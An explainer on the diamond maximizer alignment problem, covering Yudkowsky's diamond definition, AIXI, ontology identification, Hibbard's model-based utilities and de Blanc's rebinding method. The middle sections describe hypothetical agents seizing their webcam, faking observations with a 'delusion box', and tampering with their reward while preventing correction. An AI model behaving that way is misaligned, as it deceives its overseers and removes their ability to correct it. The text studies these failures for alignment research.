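# The diamond maximizer: a test problem for giving an AI a goal about the physical world

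## What is the diamond maximizer problem?

The diamond maximizer is a thought problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals its designers intend. The task is to describe a computer program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given as much computing power as it needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Diamond maximizer* (2015) on Arbital, a website whose pages the discussion site LessWrong took over in February 2025.

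Nobody wants an AI to maximize diamond, since an agent that did it well would take apart the Earth, including its people, for carbon. Yudkowsky picked the goal because diamond has a precise physical definition. An early draft in LessWrong's edit history shows that he chose diamonds over paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal for a powerful AI, because a paperclip is harder to define. With a goal this simple, any remaining difficulty cannot come from the complexity of human values.

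### Agents, utility functions and world models

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a deliberately simplified sketch of such a system. The agent uses its observations to build an internal picture of its surroundings, then uses that picture to predict what would happen if it carried out various plans. It rates the predicted futures and acts on a plan that leads to a highly rated one.

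The internal picture is the agent's world model. The ratings come from its utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Since the agent is usually uncertain what a plan will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results to get the plan's expected utility. If utility is measured in tonnes of diamond, a plan with an even chance of yielding 100 tonnes or nothing has an expected utility of 50, so it beats a plan that yields 40 tonnes for certain. A maximizer takes whichever plan has the highest expected utility, and it would not stop at any amount of diamond.

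The last basic term is ontology, which means the kinds of things that a world model treats as existing. In a chess program, these are squares, pieces and moves. The programmer defined them and wrote the program's goal in terms of them, so the programmer knows which items in the machine's memory "the enemy king is under attack and the opponent has no legal move" refers to. But an agent that has to learn about the physical world for itself might represent it as atoms, as quantum fields, or in some scheme that no human has thought of. A goal about diamond must somehow be connected to whatever represents diamond in that scheme.

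Chess also helps explain the odd-sounding assumption of unlimited computing power. Alignment Forum's *unbounded analysis* goes back to a 1950 paper in which the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The tree of continuations is finite, because the rules force a draw if the players go long enough without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too large for any real machine to search. Shannon had an unbounded solution, meaning a procedure that would work on a big enough computer. It took another 47 years to build a practical program that could beat the world champion. Likewise, an unbounded agent is one assumed to have all the computing power it needs.

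Yudkowsky was asking for a counterpart to Shannon's 1950 chess procedure, with diamond as the goal instead of checkmate. MIRI asked what Python program would make a computer the size of Jupiter produce a lot of diamond, if the computer were connected to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories. Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, said on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015 that he would not know how to write such a program.

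### The definition of diamond

Yudkowsky defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. He defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, so the heavier forms carbon-13 and carbon-14 count along with ordinary carbon-12.

This gives an amount of diamond at a moment, and an agent choosing between plans has to compare whole futures. Yudkowsky therefore assigned utility to an entire history of the universe: the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others. For an atom, the Minkowskian interval is the time measured along its own path through space and time, which is the time that a clock travelling with the atom would show. In symbols, for a history h,

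U(h) = Σᵢ ∫ Bᵢ(τᵢ) dτᵢ

where the sum runs over all carbon atoms i, τᵢ is the time on atom i's own clock, and Bᵢ equals 1 whenever the atom has exactly four carbon neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Under this formula, a tonne of diamond that lasts a million years is worth the same as a million tonnes that last one year, so the agent has reason to start early and to protect what it has made. Moving clocks run slow, so a diamond aboard a ship travelling at 87 percent of the speed of light adds utility at half the rate of one left at home. The agent also has reason to make more carbon by building carbon nuclei out of other elements, if it can.

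The test cases that follow are not Yudkowsky's. In the first two, the definition agrees with the ordinary use of the word "diamond". The interior of a diamond crystal counts as diamond because each carbon atom there has four carbon neighbours, arranged at the corners of a tetrahedron, as the teaching site SERC (2006) explains. Graphite, the soft carbon in pencils, does not count, because its atoms lie in flat sheets and each has three neighbours.

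The definition and the ordinary meaning of "diamond" don't match for some small molecules. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has one carbon atom bonded to four others, with hydrogen filling the remaining places. Its central atom meets the definition, though nobody calls the gas diamond. Adamantane scores zero because none of its ten carbon atoms is bonded to more than three other carbons, even though together they form the smallest complete cage that could be cut out of a diamond crystal.

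Neither mismatch matters much. Yudkowsky wrote that "any crisp definition will do" as long as people would accept its unforeseen best outcomes as diamond. Only one in five carbon atoms in neopentane counts, whereas all those in a large crystal count except the small fraction at the surface. An agent with a fixed amount of carbon would therefore make large crystals rather than neopentane gas.

A form of carbon called BC8 is a harder case. Physicists predict that it forms under enormous pressure, and according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California (LLNL, 2024), theory suggests that it should also be stable under everyday conditions. Its atoms have four neighbours each, as diamond's do, so it would score exactly as well per atom, and the agent would make whichever of the two was easier to make or lasted longer. A purist could call this a flaw in the goal, but a further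 clause about crystal structure would fix it, whereas no one can say the same of definitions of happiness.

The definition once contained a serious error. Yudkowsky's first version had "exactly three other carbon atoms", and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, posted a picture of the diamond structure and asked whether that should be four. Yudkowsky agreed and changed it. The edit history at LessWrong shows that he did so in two steps, so for one revision the text measured diamond by atoms with four neighbours while the utility function still rewarded atoms with three. The companion page on ontology identification once had the same error. Carbon atoms with exactly three carbon neighbours form graphite, so an agent built to the first version would have filled the universe with graphite and given real diamond no value. One reader's comment was enough to fix the error, but only because the goal was so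 simple that a wrong number stood out.

### What the problem removes and what it keeps

The crisp goal removes a set of problems that arise when a designer specifies something that only resembles what they want. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the basic pattern. A designer thinks of some plans, sees that the one a utility function scores highest is pleasant, and concludes that an AI with that utility function will be pleasant. But the AI searches more plans and finds a higher-scoring one that the designer never thought of.

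In the standard example, Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the plan with the most smiles would fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains that producing the greatest number of smiles means making each one as small as possible, and that in general the highest-scoring plan pushes everything the designer forgot to mention to some extreme. The same page says the exception would be a value simple enough to specify in full, because the most extreme outcome would then be the one people wanted. Diamond is supposed to be such a case, since the most extreme outcome is just more diamond.

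MIRI also asked readers to ignore side effects and pretend not to care how the computer makes the diamond or what it dismantles to get carbon. The problem assumes unlimited computing power, so efficiency does not matter either.

Many difficulties remain. The computer may be impossibly large, but Yudkowsky specified that it is a physical object inside the universe it acts on, which raises problems of self-reference. An agent that can rewrite its own code has to keep the goal of making diamond after the rewrite, and any machines it builds to work for it need the same goal. It also has to understand that damage to its hardware would change or end its thinking. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, lacks this understanding. According to the Alignment Forum's *anvil problem*, Yudkowsky complained that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.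 A diamond maximizer that also lacked this understanding might take apart its own circuits for their carbon.

Other agents make the problem harder. Yudkowsky noted that a diamond maximizer may meet agents that can model it well, or may need to cooperate with other diamond maximizers. It then faces what he called Newcomblike problems, named after a puzzle in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second box. The prediction depends on how the player decides, and theories of rational choice disagree about what to do. More computing power does not remove the difficulty. According to the Alignment Forum's discussion of self-modifying agents, an agent must be larger than any agent it simulates exactly, so two equal agents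 cannot simulate each other exactly. Each has to reason while uncertain about the result of a computation, which the literature calls logical uncertainty.

The program must also work in the real universe, whose fundamental laws its designers may not know. It must learn those laws while being a physical part of that universe, and it must keep the same goal as it learns. Ontology identification is the problem of tying a goal to the right things in a world model whose form is unknown or will change.

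Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed a different idealization in a comment on Yudkowsky's text. Instead of one very big physical computer, he would imagine a world full of machines powerful enough to answer questions about their own behaviour. This would keep self-reference in the problem but remove limits on computation. He also doubted that making diamond is much easier than what researchers really care about. Alex Turner went further and chose not to aim for a maximizer. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how training might produce a diamond-making AI.

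### The unreflective diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky offered his own reduced version, the unreflective diamond maximizer, which runs on what he called a Cartesian hypercomputer. A hypercomputer is an imaginary machine that can finish computations no ordinary computer could. Arbital's *Hypercomputer* says it is exceptionally unlikely that our universe contains one, but keeps the term so that theorists can ask what an impossible program would do if it ran.

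"Cartesian" alludes to Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* defines such an agent as one that is separate from its environment, with only sensory information coming in and only motor commands going out. The environment can affect its thinking only through its senses, and an anvil cannot damage it. By contrast, a mushroom can change how a person thinks as well as what they see, because brains are made of the same kind of stuff as mushrooms. Yudkowsky also ruled out Newcomblike problems, so the agent does not need to reason about others who are reasoning about it.

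These stipulations remove the problems of self-reference, other agents and logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky judged it plausible, but did not prove, that the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification. The remaining problem is how to make an agent care about diamond, assuming it can compute anything and nothing can interfere with it.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an example of how easy the goal would be to specify if the designer knew the form of the world model. In the example, the agent represents every atom as a token, marks carbon with the number 6, and follows each token with a list of the atoms bonded to it. A carbon atom inside a diamond then appears as a 6 followed by a list of exactly four other 6s. The utility function has to count such entries in each predicted future, which a beginning programmer could write code to do.

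The example is deliberately unrealistic, and Arbital's page describes two ways the real situation differs from it. First, the designers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can define a carbon atom by its protons and a proton by its quarks, but something unknown may underlie the quarks, and a definition based on today's physics may not fit what the agent discovers. Yudkowsky's early draft said the definition would do as long as the universe works roughly as physicists think, but he later cut that proviso. Second, even if physics were complete and the designers knew exactly what diamond is, they might have no idea where the diamonds are represented in the mass of data that makes up the agent's learned model. They know to look for a 6 in the toy example, but nobody has labelled anything in a model the agent built for itself.

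### The intended inference

Yudkowsky proposed the problem to support a claim about why alignment is difficult. One explanation is that human values are complicated. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the thesis that an AI that had to do the right thing without consulting people any further would need a great deal of information in its utility function, and that no short rule could replace this information.

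The page illustrates this with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human being in a perfect simulation. The teacher then has to explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the earlier ones did not imply. Diamond doesn't have this problem, because saying that each carbon atom is bonded to exactly four others more or less completes the explanation.

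The diamond maximizer shows that the complexity thesis cannot explain all of the difficulty of giving an AI a goal. The list of values has only one entry, which is precisely defined, and computing power is unlimited, yet nobody can write the program. The rest of the difficulty would remain even if philosophers or learning algorithms produced a complete list of human values.

The argument depends on the fact that researchers could not write the program in 2015. This does not show that the program is impossible, or even very complicated; Shannon's chess procedure is short, and nobody had it a century earlier. A critic could also object that the definition only looks simple because it borrows words like "proton" and "bond" from physics, and Yudkowsky left the exact meaning of "bound" to the reader. Perhaps the complexity is hidden in those words. But it would then lie in connecting words to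 the physical world, and the objection would concede most of Yudkowsky's point, because any goal about that world would need the same connection, whether or not it involved human values.

He also argued that if no one can say how to make a lot of diamond with unlimited computing power, no one is ready to produce something as intricate as a good future with real computers. Christiano reached a related conclusion in a comment on Arbital's page about complexity. He wrote that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, people would still be far from ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish, and that this was "just about the easiest imaginable case". He took this as a reason to doubt that the exact degree of complexity in human values matters much for policy.

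## Why is unlimited computing power not enough?

Unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because the rules of chess define the task exactly, while defining what counts as driving a car is already a hard problem (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of the problem of intelligence in general. A diamond maximizer could plausibly start from AIXI, which is a complete description of an agent that learns about an unknown world with no limit on computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, still calls AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

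### How AIXI works

In each numbered cycle, AIXI outputs an action, such as a motor command, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

AIXI starts with no information about where rewards come from. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and print a sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI considers every such program and drops any whose output disagrees with what has happened so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted programs that remain.

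Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the agent in one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a program, ℓ(q) for its length in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) for its weight. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what q prints if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ. The last Σ adds up the weights of the programs that print exactly the observations o and rewards r under consideration, including those the agent has already received. The current cycle is k and the last cycle of the agent's life is m, so rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward still to come. The other Σ signs add up over everything the agent might perceive in each coming cycle, and each max picks the best action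 for that cycle. The Σ and max signs alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after seeing the results of earlier ones, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest result, which AIXI takes as aₖ.

Suppose only two programs have survived, one cycle remains, and AIXI can go left or right. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. A 12-bit program predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, so left scores 4/4096, right scores 3/4096, and AIXI goes left. If the 12-bit program predicted a reward of 5 for right, AIXI would go right.

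Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments get more weight. It can still do badly in a particular environment. In Hutter's example, the first action leads irrevocably to heaven or hell, and an agent with no prior information has to guess which action leads where.

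No ordinary computer, however large, can run AIXI. Hutter calls its choices "limit-computable", which means a machine can produce better and better approximations but can't in general tell when its current answer is final. AIXI would need a hypercomputer like the one Yudkowsky allowed for the unreflective diamond maximizer.

Hutter also designed a finite variant, AIXI-tl. It considers programs of at most l bits that output an action and an estimate of the future reward. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to estimate a higher reward than AIXI's formula would give them. In every cycle it runs each of these programs for at most t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. The running time per cycle grows as t·2^l, and a limit of only 100 bits already allows about 10³⁰ programs.

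Arbital uses the name more loosely, for a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are limited to programs that are shorter than l bits and run in less than time t. Hutter first considered a similar design but rejected it as useless in practice because it still planned by brute force. The difference matters little for the diamond maximizer, because both versions make the computation finite without including a definition of diamond.

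### Replacing reward with diamonds

The obvious way to turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer is to delete the rewards from the formula and put an amount of diamond in their place. Different programs can imply different amounts, so the new term has to go inside the sum over programs:

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · D(q, a₁…aₘ)

Here D would be the amount of diamond that exists, according to program q, if the agent takes actions a₁ to aₘ. D is the only part of the formula without an exact meaning. Defining it would require a rule that takes any program and returns the amount of diamond that exists according to that program, and nobody knows how to write one.

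According to Arbital, the problem is how AIXI treats its hypotheses, which are programs. AIXI compares each program's outputs with the signals from its webcam, which gives the outputs a fixed meaning, but nothing fixes the meaning of what happens inside the program. As Hutter put it in 2012, "Any ontology is implicit in these programs." A program might contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom, and the designers would still not know the model's format or where to look in it for diamonds.

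A hypercomputer doesn't help with this. It could run every program to the end and record each step, but the designers would have no way to interpret the inner states it recorded. A chess programmer can write the test for checkmate in advance, but here the designers have no such test. AIXI-tl has the same gap. In Hutter's version, someone would have to prove that a program never overstates the diamond it will produce, and that statement already contains D.

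Arbital argues informally that no general rule exists, and gives a good example. One program might predict the webcam well by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and then giving that civilization a motive to predict the webcam's next bits. To get an amount of diamond out of this program, D would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond. Even then, this would work only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there was in the outer universe, where AIXI is.

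A more ordinary program could also cause trouble. AIXI keeps programs that predict its observations, and a diamond buried deep in a distant planet may never affect what AIXI observes. The shortest program that predicts the webcam images may therefore leave out that diamond, and even a perfect decoder would then miss it.

Arbital's toy example leaves out two difficulties, which Arbital calls unknown substrate (what diamonds ultimately consist of) and unknown representation (how the agent's model encodes them). The black-box argument against AIXI is about representation, and it would hold even if the designers knew the universe's physics completely. An agent can also face the substrate problem alone. Arbital's AIXI-atomic considers only worlds made of classical atoms, so its designers could count the diamonds in its models, but the real universe is not made of such atoms.

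### Rewarding pictures of diamonds

A designer might define the goal in terms of the outputs, since they are the readable part, and have the agent maximize pictures of diamonds on its webcam. AIXI can do this without any D. But according to Arbital, the agent would then do best to build a machine that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Real diamonds in front of the lens would also count, but they are harder to get than an image file and add nothing to the score once pictures fill the feed.

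*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarizes a more formal argument of this kind, made by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Going for the box is worth at least P, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Ignoring the box is worth at most rP + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if the box doesn't exist. The box is therefore the better choice whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r).

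For an agent that could honestly fill 80 percent of its webcam frames with diamonds, the threshold is about 83 percent. Once P exceeds that, the agent chooses the box. Ring and Orseau argued that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, though Hibbard says their arguments are not complete proofs. The inequality is simple, however, and doesn't depend on how the agent forms its beliefs.

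Hutter had considered this possibility in 2003 and was less worried. He granted that AIXI might hack its reward feedback but thought it would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival. This argument does little to solve the diamond problem. The unreflective diamond maximizer runs on a machine that nothing in the world can damage, so faking its webcam feed puts it in no danger. Even a vulnerable agent could fake the feed and then use its intelligence to protect the fake.

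Moving the score inside the agent doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with it either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether people want it to gather rocks or diamonds. The agent finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and preventing anyone from correcting it.

Goals about percepts, meaning whatever reaches the agent through its inputs, do have one real advantage. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, observed that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when an agent replaces its model of the world, so a goal about percepts never loses its meaning. He rejected such goals anyway. The people who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment, he wrote, and a reward signal is only a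 proxy for those changes. He wanted the utility function itself to contain the information about what the builders care about, so that it would not sit in an external system that the agent might manipulate. (His own method translates goals from one model to another, but it starts from a model that programmers wrote by hand.)

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows any continuous utility function in place of AIXI's sum of rewards. Continuous roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. This condition is needed because some goals have no best plan. If an agent can collect a reward of 1 − 1/t once, at any time t it chooses, waiting one more step is always better, so it never collects. A diamond maximizer could likewise put off making diamond forever if another year of building factories always increased its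 eventual output. But the utility function still takes the history of actions and percepts as its input, and diamond in a sealed vault affects that history only through what the agent perceives.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard proposed a way around this in the same paper. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the model's states. He illustrated the idea with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based this judgement on a picture of the house built up from past observations, and he had a reason to avoid anything that would make that picture less accurate.

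In symbols, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where q is the model, z is a possible sequence of its hidden states, P(z | h, q) is the probability of that sequence given the history, and u_q is the utility of the history and the hidden states together. AIXI averages over all the programs that fit its history, but Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable one. For a diamond maximizer, u_q would measure the diamond in the hidden states.

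Hibbard tested the idea on paper in two tiny worlds. In the first, three on/off variables change in a regular pattern, except that one of them has a 1 percent chance of taking the wrong value at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a delusion box. Hibbard proved that once the agent has learned the correct model, it doesn't use the box. Faked observations don't change the hidden variable, and they hide the information the agent needs to guess correctly after a random change.

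In the other world, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe directly. It can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. With the box switched on, its average would fall to 0.5.

These results show that an agent can have a goal about something it doesn't directly perceive, and that such a goal can give it a reason to keep its senses accurate. Hibbard acknowledged that he had worked through examples and had not proved anything about a broad class of agents. He also noted that in a fully deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it loses that reason.

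The bigger gap is in u_q, which is the missing function D applied to one model at a time. In Hibbard's proposal, the designer specifies the thing that matters, and an algorithm matches the specification to some structure in the learned model. In the first toy world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. The models there are also networks of separate variables, which are much easier to search than arbitrary programs. For the real world, Hibbard assumed a matching algorithm without describing one. He accepted that a specification might match nothing, in which case the agent would fail or keep learning to try to find a match. He also accepted that the match might change as the model improved. He restated the proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he pointed out that the utility function must take the agent's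 entire history as input, because the model it refers to depends on that history.

Hibbard thought designers of agents for the physical world would know enough to write workable specifications, and he cited research on recognizing people and objects from descriptions and images. But an image recognizer works only on images, and a learned model's hidden states could be in any format. The only images the model is sure to produce are its predictions of the webcam feed, and an agent that maximizes diamonds in those predictions will take control of the webcam.

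## What happens to the goal when the agent discovers new physics?

Hibbard's matching algorithm would be easy to write if the designers fixed the form of the learned model in advance. Arbital's AIXI-atomic does this by considering only hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms that obey the physics of about 1900. A short piece of code can then count the diamond in any predicted future, which defines the function D that was missing from AIXI's formula. But D stops working as intended when the agent finds evidence that atoms have parts.

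### AIXI-atomic and the giant computer

The designers in this thought experiment know chemistry but not nuclear physics. *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong tutorial on the problem, limits the hypotheses to universes of up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years. The agent runs on a hypercomputer, so it can simulate all of these universes in full.

Even in 1900, classical physics got some everyday phenomena badly wrong. It implied, for example, that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The designers may therefore add ad hoc rules until the simulations reproduce everything they have observed. They also have to tell the agent how a universe of atoms relates to the bits arriving from its webcam. To simplify this, every simulated universe contains exactly one hypercomputer, and the agent knows a function that turns the simulated light falling on its webcam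 into predicted bits.

AIXI-atomic otherwise works much as AIXI does, but it maximizes expected diamond instead of expected reward. It would plausibly be a working diamond maximizer in a universe that consisted of classical atoms.

In our universe, the agent would eventually see something like radium turning into radon, which an indivisible atom cannot do. It can't conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. It could add an exception to the laws of physics for each surprising observation, but every exception makes the hypothesis longer and so reduces its weight. It could also suppose that the universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The computer takes a long description, but the same description also predicts every later quantum experiment. If each exception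 adds 100 bits and the computer adds 100,000, the computer becomes the better explanation after 1,000 exceptions. Arbital acknowledges that this hypothesis "seems silly" to us, but it is probably the simplest one left.

If the hypothesis were true, everything the agent had ever seen, including any diamond, would be a pattern in the computer's memory. The counting code counts only atoms in the outer universe, so a diamond inside the simulation scores nothing. AIXI-atomic therefore acts to increase the amount of diamond in whatever outer universe might contain such a computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The agent could affect the outer universe only by influencing the computer, and any diamond it made in our universe would be a side effect.

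One might blame the failure on leaving quantum universes off the list of hypotheses. LessWrong considers a version that includes them, with code that returns zero for any universe in which it finds no fundamental carbon atoms. The expected utility of an action a is then

P(atomic) · E[diamond | a, atomic] + P(quantum) · 0

The last term is zero for every action, so only the first can affect how the agent ranks actions, however small P(atomic) becomes. An agent that gave atomic universes a chance of one in a million would pass up a galaxy of real diamonds for a slight gain in those universes. It would behave just like an agent that considered quantum universes impossible. AIXI-atomic values only what Arbital calls "fundamental carbon", and our universe has none. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) uses the term "warrantless goal" for a similar case, in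 which someone sets a machine to find his sister but has no sister.

Designers today would include quantum physics from the start and avoid this failure. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, so a design that works only if current physics is final depends on a large assumption. Arbital recommends at least marking it as an assumption.

### Utility rebinding and carbon-14

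A chemist who learned about atomic nuclei in 1911 kept using the word "carbon" and came to understand it as a name for atoms whose nuclei have a certain charge, rather than concluding that diamonds had never existed. Utility rebinding is the corresponding step for an artificial agent. It means redefining the terms of the agent's utility function so that the function still applies after the ontology has changed. For AIXI-atomic, "carbon atom" should become "nucleus with six protons", and a bond should become a sharing of electrons. Arbital reports no general formula for doing this, not even a candidate.

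Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that people who learn that X is made of Y should, by default, feel about Y as they felt about X. Suppose someone wants the world to be warm and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that real heat does not exist, or they could accept that the moving particles are heat and go on wanting it. Arbital recommends the second response as the way people should treat their values, but doesn't claim that every mind must work this way. An agent that lost all interest in warmth would be just as consistent. Requiring AIXI-atomic to be consistent would therefore not be enough to make it rebind its goal to the new physics, and its designers would have to build in the rule.

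The default also requires knowing which Y has replaced X, and there may be more than one candidate. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. A carbon-14 nucleus has two more neutrons, which make the atom heavier but leave its chemical bonds the same. Designers who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether carbon-14 counted as carbon. Any rule that rewrites "carbon atom" in terms of protons and neutrons will either include carbon-14 or exclude it, even if nobody considered the question. Yudkowsky's definition counts every nucleus with six protons, but he already knew nuclear physics when he wrote it.

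Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether people should care about it as they do about each other. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can apply the word "person" without trouble. Once they learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, they have to decide which of these matter, and their answer will determine whether a chimpanzee, with its smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, counts as a person. Even clear facts about chimpanzees may not settle the question. People weigh many considerations in answering it, and Arbital infers that rebinding a utility function could likewise involve arbitrarily complex values.

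Deciding which isotopes count as carbon seems to bring back the complicated values that the choice of diamond was supposed to keep out, but a poor decision would do little harm. Carbon-14 is so rare that either answer would hardly affect the total. Carbon-13, which makes up about 1 percent of natural carbon, is a better test. If it did not count, about 5 percent of the atoms in a natural diamond would stop scoring, because each carbon-13 atom would also disqualify its four neighbours. The agent would then have a reason to purify its carbon. Its designers could accept that, but not a similar mistake about what counts as a person. Arbital suggests first asking how an agent would rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind, and then how it could recognize a borderline case and ask about it.

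The agent could ask its programmers how its goal applies under the new physics. But if its instructions define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and it now finds only quantum fields, it may not know where to look for them. A commenter on Arbital's page argued that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again, and that its idea of a programmer would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. That seems right for an agent that learned the concept from experience. The argument doesn't apply to an agent whose programmers wrote the definition by hand in terms of atoms, as AIXI-atomic's programmers did for diamond.

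The choice is harder in some examples than in others. *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers on the subject tend to pick cases where it is moderately obvious what people would want. The move from atoms to nuclei is such a case, because the new theory describes the same objects in finer detail.

### De Blanc's corridor

In 2011, Peter de Blanc tried to turn rebinding into an explicit calculation. His agent's model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a matrix T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent begins with an old model O₀, for which its programmers wrote a utility function U, and comes to believe that a new model O₁ is more accurate.

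De Blanc looked for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. Each new state gets the utility of the old state it maps to, written U∘φ. The map is stochastic, so it can map a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The agent then averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

He wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states were labelled. If the models had the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they were nearly the same, it should come close. To measure closeness, he added a second map, φ⁻¹, which runs from old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. One can then predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with φ, applying the old model's T, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. This should be as close as possible to the new model's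 direct prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also assign similar observations to corresponding states, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

In symbols, the method picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where x runs over the actions. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two terms about observations, and the matrices in them cannot be multiplied. His description in words gives the terms above.)

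His example is a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 on the fourth square and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points. The searches ended in several different places, and the best of them gave this φ, in which each column shows how a new square is divided among the old ones:

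| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the new middle square is split about evenly between the two old middle squares. To translate the goal, one multiplies each row by the utility of its old square and adds up each column. Only the fourth old square has any utility, so the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The goal carries over exactly, and the robot walks to the end of the longer corridor.

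De Blanc did not try a goal in the middle of the corridor, where the result is less clear. Suppose the robot's goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. Only the third row counts, and the utilities of the five new squares are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The robot would go to the fourth square and regard the third as about half as good. In effect, it would interpret its goal as "one step from the right end". The programmers might equally have meant "two steps from the left end", which is now the third square. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old model, so the goal was ambiguous in the same way as in the carbon-14 case, and the method resolves the ambiguity without consulting anyone.

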